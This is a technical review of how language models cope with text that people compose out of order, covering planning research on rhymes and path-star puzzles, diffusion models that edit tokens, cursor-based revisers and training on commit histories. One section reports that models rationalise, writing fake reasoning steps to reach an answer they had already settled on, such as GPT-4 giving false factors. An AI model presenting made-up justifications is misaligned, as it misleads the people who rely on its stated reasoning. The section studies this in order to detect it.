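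Newer base models are less useful for studying the effect of edited text, because many have trained on reasoning traces. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested write "wait" about once or twice per 1,000 tokens. People who read only a reasoning model's final answer may still see few retractions, because the corrections can stay in the trace.

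## Generating front to back what people composed out of order

The abstract comes first in a research paper, but researchers often write it last, once they know the results. A model that generates the paper in a single pass has to write the abstract before there are any results to summarise.

Let a stand for the abstract and b for the body. The probability of an abstract is a sum over all the bodies it could introduce:

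p(a) = Σ_b p(b) p(a | b)

By the chain rule, both orders give a complete paper the same probability:

p(b) p(a | b) = p(a) p(b | a)

Authors know a trial's result before they write the abstract, but a model generating the paper in a single pass writes the abstract first. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the body reports that the drug works in 40 percent of papers on drug trials. The abstract announces a success in 90 percent of those papers and, because some authors exaggerate, in 5 percent of the rest. An ideal predictor would announce a success in 39 percent of its abstracts, and it would follow about 92 percent of those with a body that reports one. In either order, 36 percent of papers report a success in both the abstract and the body.

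Generating the abstract before the body gives the same probabilities as generating it afterward, but requires different computation. A real model can't sum the probabilities over every possible body before it writes the first sentence. It can work out something about the results internally first, or it can write a plausible abstract and then make the body fit.

Suppose the abstract gives an average improvement of 7.4 points over five tests. The authors had five results and calculated their average. A model that writes the abstract first has to produce five results that average 7.4. If it writes 9.1, 3.8, 12.0 and 6.5 for the first four, it must then work out that the fifth has to be 5.6. If the first four are too high, no believable fifth number will be left. The results of a real experiment have to be in the prompt, because the model can't get them by anticipating later text or by staying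 consistent with what it has already written.

### A product before its factors

Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8051 takes a moment with pencil and paper, but someone who starts from 8051 and tries each prime in turn needs 23 divisions to find 83. Yet a writer who has done the multiplication may well put the product first and write "8051 = 83 × 97".

Suppose many writers each choose two different primes between 50 and 100 at random, multiply them, and write the product followed by the factors, with the smaller one first. Of the 45 possible products, only 8051 and 8633 begin with 8, so the correct probability of 8 as the first digit is 2/45. The next digit is 0 or 6 with equal probability, and after "80" the rest of the line is certain. The whole line beginning with 8051 therefore has a probability of 1/45, the same as the chance of choosing 83 and 97.

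A model could memorise 45 products. If the primes had 300 digits each, the writer would still only have to multiply them, but the model would have to factor the product to predict them, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on ordinary computers.

A person can choose two factors at random and keep them in mind while writing the product. An ordinary model can't make this random choice internally, because the prefix determines its internal activity and chance enters only when a program samples a token. It could pick a pair of factors internally, but it would pick the same pair every time it received that prefix. To write as many different lines as people do, it must leave the choice open until the sampled digits of the product narrow it down, and then work out the factors from those digits. With a reasoning trace, the model can write the factors first and multiply them before it answers.

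### Predicting ordinary text backwards

*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a perfect model would have the same perplexity whatever fixed order it predicted the tokens in. Real models do slightly better in the reading direction. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024), Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler trained pairs of models that were identical except that one predicted the next token and the other the previous one.

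When the forward and backward models each had 405 million parameters and were trained on about 27 billion tokens, the backward model had a higher loss in both English (2.902 compared with 2.88) and French (2.862 compared with 2.788). Its perplexity was therefore about 2 percent higher in English and 8 percent higher in French. The gap grew as context increased from 16 to 512 tokens, and it was much smaller in very small models. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some relationships are easier to compute in one direction, and they built an artificial data set in which the gap depends on how hard it is to factor numbers.

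The perplexity gap between forward and backward models may make little difference in use. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), backward models of three sizes had higher perplexity than forward models on neuroscience papers but did about as well on BrainBench, a neuroscience test.

These experiments don't measure the effect of writing order. A backward model predicts the body before the abstract, the order in which the authors wrote them, but it also predicts the words of each sentence in reverse, and people don't write sentences that way. Researchers could measure the effect more directly by training one model on papers with the abstract first and another on the same papers with the abstract last, leaving the sentences unchanged.

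### Stories and code that depend on a later part

Python files usually begin with import statements, which load the libraries that the code needs. A programmer who finds at line 80 that a function has to search text for a pattern can go back to the top and add `import re`. Keystroke logs record writers making similar insertions in prose. A model has to write the imports before the code that uses them, so it must predict which libraries that code will need. If it leaves one out, Python still allows it to import the library further down, although the file will look less tidy.

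Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a novel that opens with a conflict, then tells a backstory, and finally uses the backstory to resolve the conflict. The author needs to have the backstory in mind before writing the conflict. During training, however, a model predicts the resolution from text that already includes the conflict and backstory, often by simple deduction. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the model would therefore never learn how the author chose those earlier parts, and would invent conflicts and backstories arbitrarily, then force a resolution on them.

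They did not test this on novels because it is hard to measure whether a resolution is forced. They used a simplified version instead, the path-star task, which is the map puzzle introduced at the start.

### The path-star task step by step

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives a small example with three arms from point 4: 4–9–1–3, 4–8–2–7 and 4–5–10–6. The prefix lists the nine links in random order, beginning with 9–1 and 10–6, then gives 4 as the centre and 7 as the goal. The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The table shows what the model has to do at each step under teacher forcing.

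| True path so far | Next number | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Trace the route back from 7 to 2 to 8 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Look up the link that starts with 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Look up the link that starts with 2 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the single-link lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Because the lookup is enough to predict every step after the first, only the first step trains the model to trace the route back.

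Learning from that one step is difficult because the model has to combine several lookups internally, and if any of them is wrong, the result is usually no better than a guess. With 10 possible operations at each of four stages, for example, there would be 10,000 combinations, and nothing in training would indicate that one of them was nearly right.

The models fitted all 200,000 training puzzles but chose the right arm in new ones no more often than chance (about 20 percent with five arms). When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it was the wrong one. Models trained on the same routes written from the goal back to the centre solved the puzzle, because reversing the order turns every step into a single lookup.

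### How general the failure is

Frydenlund doubts that the puzzle reveals a general problem with next-token prediction. In the 2024 experiments, a small model failed in the original setting. When the links of each arm stayed in order and the question came before the map, it succeeded in all 11 trials at each of four sizes. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from having to reassemble the arms from a shuffled list.

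Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then found several small changes that let ordinary models learn the puzzle with the links still shuffled. One was to hide some of the true earlier steps during training, another was to ask for a route to any point on an arm instead of always to its tip, and a third was to mix maps with arms of different lengths. Frydenlund explains that each change gives the model easier versions of the same problem, such as tracing back two links before five.

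In another variant, the models first had to list the starting point of every arm together with its tip. This task requires no choice between arms, but the models learned it in only 4 of 80 trials. They found the starting points and the tips but could not match them. Frydenlund concludes that the puzzle is hard because the models have to trace the arms, and that the problem should be much weaker, if it exists at all, in more complex tasks. But none of the changes worked reliably on larger maps, and these experiments did not include stories either.

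A model may also find a distant connection more easily if it learned the facts in training. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had models memorise the links of a single map with up to 50,000 points. They then trained the models to give only the first step of a route, which models could not learn in the original puzzle. The models chose correctly up to 100 percent of the time on arms whose routes they had not seen. They had come to represent points on the same arm in similar ways, so they could compare the goal with each possible first step instead of tracing the whole route.

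So whether next-token training teaches a model to look ahead depends on how the problem is presented and what the model already knows. The original result still shows that a model can predict nearly every token of a text without learning how its author chose the beginning.

### Putting the future earlier in the training text

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the problem by changing the training text. Their method, Trelawney, inserts a copy of a later passage earlier in a document, between two special markers. For example, a sentence from a story's ending might appear just before the scene that leads to that ending. The model trains on a mixture of altered and unaltered documents. It is not trained to predict the opening marker, because otherwise it would produce the marker in unpredictable places.

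When the model generates text, a program can insert the opening marker and let the model write its own goal before it continues. A user can also supply the goal. The table gives the percentage of path-star puzzles solved when the method copied a random part of the route that never included the difficult first step.

| Map | Ordinary training | Trelawney, answering directly | Trelawney, writing a goal first |
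|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, length 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 arms, length 5 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 arms, length 5 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 arms, length 10 | 50 | 50 | 91 |

On the shorter maps, the model learned to look ahead even without writing a goal, but on the longest routes it had to write one. The method needs no record of how people wrote the documents, because the inserted passages come from the finished text.

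Developers can also change what the model predicts. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains models to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear. Models trained this way perfectly solved a map with five arms of length five, while models trained to predict four tokens at once did not.

### Rhymes planned a line ahead

Large models look ahead in some ordinary writing, even with standard training. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They had expected it to write word by word without much forethought, but found that it looked ahead. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

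Researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that each correspond to a word or idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The earlier words had changed to suit the new ending, so the model had been using the planned word to build the line. When they suppressed the rhyme instead, the line ended in "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

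The researchers could also insert a plan. They activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended the next line with that word 70 percent of the time. A poem about rain continued with "And all the world is wet and green". In the couplet about the carrot, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed the plan.

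In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words before it. Reading the later word from the model's activity is not enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict the later numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them.

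One study tested Qwen3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model has to anticipate "accountant", which is only one word ahead. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. In couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom wrote the line to lead up to it.

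In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found more planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At the end of a couplet's first line, they steered each model toward a different rhyme. Gemma 2 9B had continued one couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but after steering toward words like "light" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the second line led up to its rhyme, they removed the first line and the second line's last word, then had the model fill in the ending. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line already pointed to that rhyme.

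The location of the plan differs between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. Replacing that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the rhyme up to 63 percent of the time in Gemma 3 27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, because those models kept using information from the last word of the first line. Steering at that word, which worked in every model Maar and colleagues tested, may therefore change the sound the model has to match without changing any plan for a particular word.

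All these plans cover a short distance. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, and Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead in general text no better than a guess based on word frequency. A model could still represent the general direction of a paragraph without having selected any particular word. But evidence about couplets can't show that a model has determined a paper's results before it writes the abstract.

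### Changing the background to fit the story

A model that cannot plan far ahead can reinterpret what it has already written. The writer Gwern proposes this for text adventures in *Better Fiction via Retcon Planning*. "Retcon" is short for retroactive continuity, in which an author changes the background of a story to give earlier events a new meaning. In a text adventure, the program usually invents a hidden world and a plot at the start. If the player leaves that plot, the program has to contradict itself, let the story drift or push the player back.

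Gwern would treat the hidden world as temporary. At intervals, the system keeps everything the player has seen and proposes several backgrounds that could explain it. It continues each one into a possible plot and scores the results for qualities such as coherence and believable characters. It then reduces the best one to a short description of the world and discards the detailed plot, so that it doesn't treat every minor detail as a clue. Suppose a player ignores a haunted mine and spends an hour helping a baker. The system might decide that the baker's brother disappeared in the mine.

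An ideal predictor already does something similar, because it weighs every background that fits the text so far, just as it weighs production histories. If a system drew a new background at random before every sentence, according to how probable each one was given the text so far, its stories would have exactly the same probabilities as if it had kept one background throughout. Gwern's procedure instead picks the background that makes the best story.

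A mystery is unfair if the culprit changes after the player has examined the clues, so Gwern suggests making a hidden fact harder to change as its visible consequences accumulate. The method also takes a lot of computation, since in the extreme case the system would write an entire story for every turn. Gwern knew of older, rule-based systems that work similarly, but not of any test with language models.

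### Telling a plan from a rationalisation

An opening that fits the rest of a text does not show how the model produced it. The model may have planned the later part before writing the opening, written the opening first and then the rest to support it, or written a draft in its reasoning trace.

Planning and rationalisation can overlap. Maar and colleagues note that when a prompt pushes a model toward a wrong answer, the model often writes reasoning that leads to it. The model must have had the answer in some form before it wrote the steps. A commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a forum post about the Anthropic study, likewise calls faked reasoning a special case of planning ahead. The model chooses the result of a calculation and then finds steps that reach it, just as it chooses "rabbit" and then writes a line that ends with it. Working backward is harmless in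 a poem, but the steps of a calculation are supposed to determine the answer.

A model's commitment to an answer is easier to recognise when the answer comes before the reasoning. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime and then gave false factors for it.

To separate the three processes, researchers could give a model the data from an experiment, ask it to write a paper starting with the abstract, and then change one thing at a time.

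| Process | What researchers change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning before writing | The model's internal representation of the result, before the first word of the abstract | The abstract and the body both change to match |
| Commitment and rationalisation | The claim in the finished abstract, which they replace with its opposite | The body supports the new claim, despite the data |
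| Drafting in a trace | The result in the draft, before the model starts its answer | The abstract changes to match the draft |

In the second test, a model that relied on the data would contradict the altered abstract or retract its claim. The third test also needs a comparison run with nothing altered, because a trace can be a rationalisation. If the abstract still reports the original result after researchers alter the draft, the model got that result from the data or an internal plan, and the draft had little effect.

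## Models that can go back and change their text

Someone who writes a paper's abstract last is writing its parts out of reading order, and can still change the parts they have already written. Single-pass generation allows neither, but some models can do only one of these things and others can do both. Comparing these models helps to show which ability matters more.

### Filling gaps and inserting words

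Infilling changes the usual design least. The model receives the text on both sides of a gap and writes the missing text. Developers can teach this to an ordinary model by cutting a passage out of each training document, moving it to the end and marking where it came from. The model still predicts from left to right, but its prefix includes the text that follows the gap. It could therefore use the body of a paper to write the abstract. However, a person or program has to choose the gap, and the model can't change the words around it.

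Insertion models predict where to add text as well as what to add. The Insertion Transformer of 2019 could add words anywhere in a text, and the Levenshtein Transformer of the same year could also delete them. Both process the whole text again in every round, which takes a lot of computation. Diab measured the Levenshtein Transformer at about 4.2 times the computation of an ordinary model of the same size. In 2024, Cundy and Ermon gave an ordinary model a backspace, which needs less computation.

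### Writing in several rounds

A masked diffusion model trains on finished texts in which a random share of the tokens is hidden, and it learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, it starts with a row of masks, which are placeholders for unwritten tokens. In each round, the model proposes a token for every remaining mask, and a program keeps the most probable proposals for the next round, so the last word of a sentence may appear before the first.

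The main attraction is speed, because one round can fill many positions. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with random tokens instead of masks and refines 256 at a time. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, describe it as up to four times faster than usual. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* reports that, in Google's own tests, the model wrote 1,107 tokens per second, compared with 303 for an ordinary Gemma 4 model of the same size, but scored lower on every measure of quality.

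Filling many positions at once also causes errors, because the model chooses each token independently of the others in the same round. Suppose a sentence ends with two masks, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. If the model samples both words in one round, half of the results will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". An ordinary model avoids this by choosing the second word based on the first.

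A masked diffusion model can write out of order, but in the standard procedure it can't revise a mistake like "New Angeles", because the program never changes a token that has replaced a mask.

### Token editing in LLaDA2.1

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, removed this restriction in two diffusion models with 16 and 100 billion parameters. The models write in blocks, usually of 32 tokens. The blocks follow reading order, but the tokens within a block can appear in any order. In each round, the model gives probabilities for every position in the block, and a program applies two rules:

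- **Fill.** If the position holds a mask and the most likely token has a probability above the mask threshold, the program writes that token.
- **Edit.** If the position already holds a token and the most likely token is a different one, with a probability above the edit threshold, the program replaces it.

The recommended thresholds for high quality are 0.7 and 0.5. In the example, the model's input is now "New Angeles", and it may give "York" a probability of 0.6 in the second position, so the program replaces "Angeles" with "York". But if the model also gives "Los" a probability of 0.6 in the first position, the program changes both words in the same round and produces "Los York".

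Editing mostly made the models faster. The program could accept less certain guesses because the models could repair bad ones later. On 33 tests, the 100-billion-parameter model averaged 72.3 in its fast mode and wrote 5.9 tokens per pass through the network. Its predecessor, which could not edit, averaged 72.4 with 3.1 tokens per pass. In a more cautious mode, the new model averaged 73.5 with 3.6 tokens per pass. When Bie and colleagues also let the model revise earlier blocks based on later ones, its fast-mode average on ten tests rose from 70.7 to 72.7.

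### Random errors in training, plausible errors in use

LLaDA2.1 learned to edit by restoring the original tokens in correct texts after software had replaced some of them with random ones from the vocabulary. When it generates text, though, it has to fix its own mistakes, which usually fit the context.

*Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) shows the difference with a sentence about going to a country and visiting a tower there, in which the model had to fill in the tower's name.

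| Word in the country's place | Model's first choice for the tower | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| France | Eiffel | 97% |
| (mask) | Eiffel | 82% |
| banana | Eiffel | 33% |
| Japan | Tokyo | 91% |

A random word makes the model less certain, but a plausible wrong word makes it confident of another wrong answer.

Models also tend to keep their own errors. In *Revise, Don't Freeze*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, an earlier model without token editing. Where it had written a wrong token, it predicted the same one again 70.1 percent of the time and the right one only 9.2 percent. When they let it revise its text anyway, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 55.3 to 48.0 percent, because it had never learned which of its own tokens to change.

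### Three remedies

One remedy is to train the model on its own errors. Yu and colleagues had LLaDA fill in some of the masks in a training text, then trained it to recover the true text, including where its predictions were wrong. This took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The model then kept 17.0 percent of its wrong tokens and replaced 50.2 percent with the right ones, and its accuracy with revision rose to 68.3 percent. The same amount of ordinary training left it at 46.2 percent, so the improvement came from training on errors rather than from the extra training alone. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (Yao, 2026) applied the same idea to LLaDA2.1.

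A second remedy, from Yao's *Targeted Remasking*, needs no training. It turns any token with a probability below 0.3 back into a mask, which a later round fills again. LLaDA2.1's own edit rule replaces a token only when another token has a high enough probability. In "He felt very purple", the model gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but "sad" had only 0.12 and "happy" 0.11, so "purple" stayed. Remasking can also delay a choice until the model has more context. In one answer that should have been 857, the edit rule changed the 8 to a 6 while the other two digits were still masks. With remasking, the model chose the first digit again after filling in the other two, and gave 8 a probability of 0.94.

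Neither method handles a missing or repeated word well. If a draft begins "The the mill closed in 2012", every word after the repetition is one place too late, and a model that can only replace tokens has to rewrite them all. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Replacement*, gave LLaDA2.1 two more outputs, one that deletes a token and one that inserts a mask before it. To create training examples, a program aligns an imperfect draft with the true text and finds which tokens are extra and where one is missing. The drafts come partly from the model.

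The table gives results for the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1, in percent. CMATH is a set of Chinese primary school mathematics problems.

| Remedy | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on its own errors | CMATH | 82.3 | 87.8 |
| | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 43.7 | 44.6 |
| | AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Returning suspect tokens to masks | CMATH | 82.3 | 88.3 |
| | HumanEval+ (programming) | 64.0 | 61.0 |
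| Adding insertion and deletion | Average of 12 tests | 54.9 | 57.1 |
| | Same, filling all masks in a block at once | 27.5 | 47.2 |

Remasking improved results on CMATH almost entirely by fixing cases where the model reasoned correctly but wrote the wrong answer. With the original editing, these made up 155 of its 194 wrong answers. For example, the model worked out 18 and then wrote 188. Remasking reduced these cases to 91, but errors in reasoning only fell from 39 to 38.

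The comparisons also leave some doubt about what caused the gains. Yao compared remasking with token editing, so part of the gain may come from no longer making harmful edits. Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that three other training-free remasking methods did no better than plain mask-filling at the usual block length. Yao tested training on the model's own errors without a comparison model given the same amount of ordinary training, but Yu and colleagues included one. Wang and colleagues combined insertion and deletion with training on the model's own drafts, so their gain can't be attributed to either alone. Their scores also fell on five of twelve tests, including AIME 2025, where the score dropped from 30 to 24 percent.

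The developers of LLaDA2.1 have since built insertion and deletion into *LLaDA2.2-flash*, a model with 100 billion parameters. According to inclusionAI's model card, it scores higher than the lab's ordinary model, Ling-2.6-flash, on three of eight tests of agents and lower on five, while writing about twice as fast. Revision can also be a separate step. *DELA* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves a diffusion model unchanged and trains a small controller that takes the model's complete draft and chooses whether to insert, delete, remask or stop. This raised scores in mathematics and programming by up to 5.5 points.

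### Writing with a cursor

Diab's Reviser is a standard Transformer that predicts actions instead of the next token. It can insert a token, move the cursor, delete the token to the left of the cursor, or stop, and a simple program carries out each action. Each move covers a power of two places, from 1 to 512. The table shows one way it could write "The early results were mixed", with each word as one token and ^ marking the cursor.

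| Action | Text |
|---|---|
| Insert "The" | The^ |
| Insert "results" | The results^ |
| Insert "was" | The results was^ |
| Delete | The results^ |
| Insert "were" | The results were^ |
| Insert "mixed" | The results were mixed^ |
| Move back 2 | The results^ were mixed |
| Move back 1 | The^ results were mixed |
| Insert "early" | The early^ results were mixed |
| Stop | The early results were mixed |

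That is ten actions for five words. In practice, the trained models needed 1.2 to 1.5 actions for each token they kept, so they used far less computation than diffusion models.

The model still generates its list of actions in a single pass. The mistaken "was" disappears from the text but stays in the list, which is the model's only input, so the model has to infer the current text from the list.

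Diab trained Reviser mainly on artificial writing orders, generated by a program that types a run of words, jumps to a gap elsewhere and continues. To teach deletion, the program sometimes typed a wrong word taken from nearby in the text, deleted it at once and typed the right one, much like retry data. The models learned to correct little besides this kind of mistake. When Diab planted a repeated word, the models deleted it with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87. For a plausible but wrong word, the probability was 0.05, about the same as for a correct word.

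Diab compared an editing version of Reviser with an ordinary model that rewrites the whole text. The two models were the same size and trained on the same examples. On CoEdIT, a collection of sentences with editing instructions, Reviser scored 7.2 points higher with 100 million parameters and 4.5 points higher with 300 million, and it needed a third as many steps. The score, SARI, measures how well a model adds, deletes and keeps the right words.

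Reviser's lead came from instructions to make wording more neutral, for which the rewriter changed words it should have kept. Returning those sentences unchanged would have scored 69.1, slightly more than either size of Reviser. The rewriter was better at correcting grammar. Editing therefore helped in this test mostly because it left good text alone.

Reviser did worse when it had to continue a text. Diab had three AI judges compare its continuations with those of an ordinary model, after cutting both to the same length. Codex and Claude preferred Reviser's in 16 to 31 percent of comparisons. Skywork, a smaller judge, slightly preferred Reviser's when the models had 100 million parameters and the ordinary model's when they had 300 million. Both sizes are very small, and no people judged the texts. Diab's suggested next steps are larger models and real edit histories, such as the commits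 that some developers train models on.

### Editing files by command

Ordinary models can already revise text that is stored in a file. Most coding agents do this with a find-and-replace command. The model writes the passage to find and its replacement, and a program makes the change. For example, to add a forgotten import to a Python file, the model can replace `import os` with `import os` and `import re`. It can also rewrite the whole file, but this requires generating more text when the file is long.

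The model generates each command in a single pass. The passage to find must match the file exactly, so one wrong space makes the command fail, and the model can only send another command. Zhang, Pei and colleagues' *SWE-Edit* (2026) reports that 93.4 percent of GPT-5's edits on a set of real software problems had no such formatting error. For three other models, the rates on the first 100 of those problems were between 75.6 and 82.0 percent.

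The researchers then had the main model describe each change in plain language and a smaller model carry it out. Another small model selected the relevant code to shorten the main model's input. The share of successful edits rose to 96.9 percent for GPT-5 and to between 93.9 and 95.9 percent for the other models. But the share of problems GPT-5 solved rose only from 69.9 to 72.0 percent, so failed edits had caused few of its earlier failures.

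Unlike Reviser, an agent can reread the file after a change, so it can check the current text without reconstructing it from a list of actions. But the old wording stays in the agent's prefix, where it can still influence what the model writes next.

### Whether order or correction matters more

Diffusion models allow a direct test of writing order, because the same model can fill masks in any order or strictly from left to right. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in three models that could not change a token once written. The free order was often as good or better when the models had one attempt per problem, but writing from left to right solved more problems when they had many. On a set of programming problems, with 1,024 attempts at each, one model solved 21.3 percent of the problems only from left to right and 0.6 percent only in the free order.

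Ni and colleagues explain that a model that can write words in any order writes the easy ones first. It postpones words such as "Therefore" and "Since", which determine the direction of an argument, until the surrounding text has largely determined them. As a result, its attempts explore fewer different solutions. They note that choosing the order freely has helped with puzzles such as sudoku. But the models chose their order by confidence, whereas a person who drafts the ending first usually has a reason to.

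Editing can offset this disadvantage. Wang and colleagues had their model fill all the masks in a block at once and then repair the result. On one set of programming problems, the model solved 5.3 percentage points more of the problems within 256 attempts this way than when it first wrote the words it was confident about.

Diab also tested the effect of order by training copies of Reviser on the same texts in different artificial orders. Some of the orders imitated keystroke logs from CoAuthor, a collection of texts that people wrote with an AI's help. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred a copy's output to that of the copy trained on the order in the bottom row.

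| Writing order | Moves per 100 tokens | Perplexity of the output | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0 | 16.3 | 74% | 76% |
| Left to right, with deletions | 0 | 17.7 | 82% | 80% |
| Statistics of human keystrokes | 1.0 | 17.0 | 78% | 80% |
| A model of human keystrokes | 2.6 | 18.6 | 80% | 79% |
| Runs of words with frequent jumps | 20.5 | 26.4 | – | – |

The differences between the first four rows are about as large as the chance variation between training runs. Writing in a human order therefore did not clearly help or hurt, but these human orders were nearly left to right. Bogaert made about one jump for every published word of his novel, and no one has trained a model on writing like that.

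The best evidence for correction is Yu and colleagues' improvement from 55.3 to 68.3 percent. But their model wrote about four tokens per round, so it repaired some errors that an ordinary model would not have made. At this speed, revision raised the score on a set of short programming tasks from 20.4 to 30.8 percent. With four times as many rounds, or about one per token, the original model scored 39.2 percent without revision, and the new one scored 36.6 percent with it.

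On this evidence, the ability to correct text matters more than the freedom to write it in any order, but only if the model has learned to recognise its own errors. Most corrections in these experiments repaired slips, such as a wrong digit, rather than faults in reasoning. Writing in any order has helped little outside puzzles. It could still help with long texts whose openings depend on their endings, but none of these experiments tested that.

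## Training on drafts, edits and commit histories

Most of the editing models learned from artificial mistakes, such as random or repeated words, or from their own errors. A record of how people wrote a text contains the mistakes they made and what they changed next. Some developers now add editing histories to the training data. They either use recorded histories from Wikipedia and GitHub, or have a program or a language model invent the edits that could have led to a finished text.

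Models trained on revision histories often score higher than models trained without them. But few experiments keep both the finished texts and the amount of training the same, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the histories.

### One program in three forms

Suppose a project has a Python file with one function, which averages a list of numbers. Most training sets contain only the finished file:

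```
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

The project's commits show that the first version was different. In this sequence of diffs, a plus sign marks an added line and a minus sign a deleted one:

```
Add average function
+ def average(numbers):
+     return sum(numbers) // len(numbers)

Fix rounding
-     return sum(numbers) // len(numbers)
+     return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
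```

In Python, `//` drops the fraction, so the first version gave 1 as the average of 1 and 2. A reconstructed history adds what might have happened around the edits:

1. Plan: write a function that averages a list.
2. Edit: write the function with `//`.
3. Test: the average of 1 and 2 should be 1.5, but the function returns 1.
4. Plan: use `/`, which keeps the fraction.
5. Edit: replace `//` with `/`.
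6. Test: the function returns 1.5.

The commits support only steps 2 and 5. The programmer may have run a test, noticed the mistake while rereading or heard about it from a user. Someone who has only the finished file does not know about the `//` and would probably invent a history in which the programmer wrote the function correctly the first time.

### Early models of Wikipedia edits

*PEER* (2022) presents a model trained mainly on Wikipedia's edit histories. Its name stands for plan, edit, explain, repeat. The model or its user writes a plan for changing a text, the model makes the change and explains it, and the cycle repeats.

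*Learning to Model Editing Processes*, from the same year, tests whether earlier edits help a model predict the next one. Its model, EditPro, first decides which words to keep, delete or replace and where to insert new ones, then writes the new words. The training data had about 2.5 million revisions from Wikipedia and 2.3 million from 700 Python projects. When EditPro received the two previous edits as well as the current version, its perplexity on the next edit fell from 57.3 to 50.8 on Wikipedia and from 34.2 to 29.5 on code.

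Some of the improvement on Wikipedia comes from edits that undo vandalism. If a vandal replaces a paragraph with nonsense, the next editor usually restores it, and a model given the vandal's edit can predict the restored words. On these edits, giving the model one earlier edit lowered the perplexity of the new words from 123.9 to 67.8.

EditPro also learned to produce vandalism. In one sample, it replaced most of a sentence about Europe with random letters, then restored part of it in the next edit. The study measures how well a model predicts edits, so it does not show whether training on edits leads to better finished articles.

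### Commits and pull requests

Developers now train on far more edits, mostly of code. For its 8-billion-parameter code models, ByteDance collected 74 million commits from 140,000 established GitHub projects, according to *Seed-Coder* (2025). In each example, the model receives the commit message, an outline of the project and the five most relevant files, and predicts which files changed and how. The commits come to about 100 billion tokens, but the model trained on 6 trillion in total, so its benchmark scores can't show how much the commits contributed.

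Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, compared models trained with and without pull requests. They started with 16.4 million pull requests and removed those written by bots, those that projects had not accepted and those that changed no source code. Of the 3 million that remained, they used 2 million, or 17.7 billion tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on these during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training, and then fine-tuned it to fix reported problems.

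The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. The model has to change the project's code, and automated tests check the result. The table compares three models that went through the same fine-tuning.

| Midtraining | Problems solved | Changes in a usable format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 81.8% |
| 17.4 billion tokens of pull requests, prepared in the usual way | 20.4% | 82.4% |
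| 17.7 billion tokens of pull requests, prepared by Zhu and colleagues | 30.6% | 95.2% |

Both midtrained models learned from past changes, so the 10-point gap between them comes from how the researchers selected and presented those changes. The usual format identifies a change by line numbers. Zhu and colleagues instead gave the old passage and its replacement, the same format the model had to use in the test. In a comparison using only the Python pull requests, switching to line numbers lowered the score from 27.8 to 24.4 percent. Keeping their own format but leaving out the users' original reports of the problems lowered it to 25.7 percent.

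Practice with the format explains only part of the gain. Training on pull requests also raised the score from 19.5 to 24.7 percent when the model worked as an agent with different editing commands. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that require no editing, the model improved from 54.1 to 59.8 percent during midtraining, while the model trained on the usual format fell to 47.6 percent. But the researchers did not train a model on finished files from the same projects, so some of the gain could come from training on more code.

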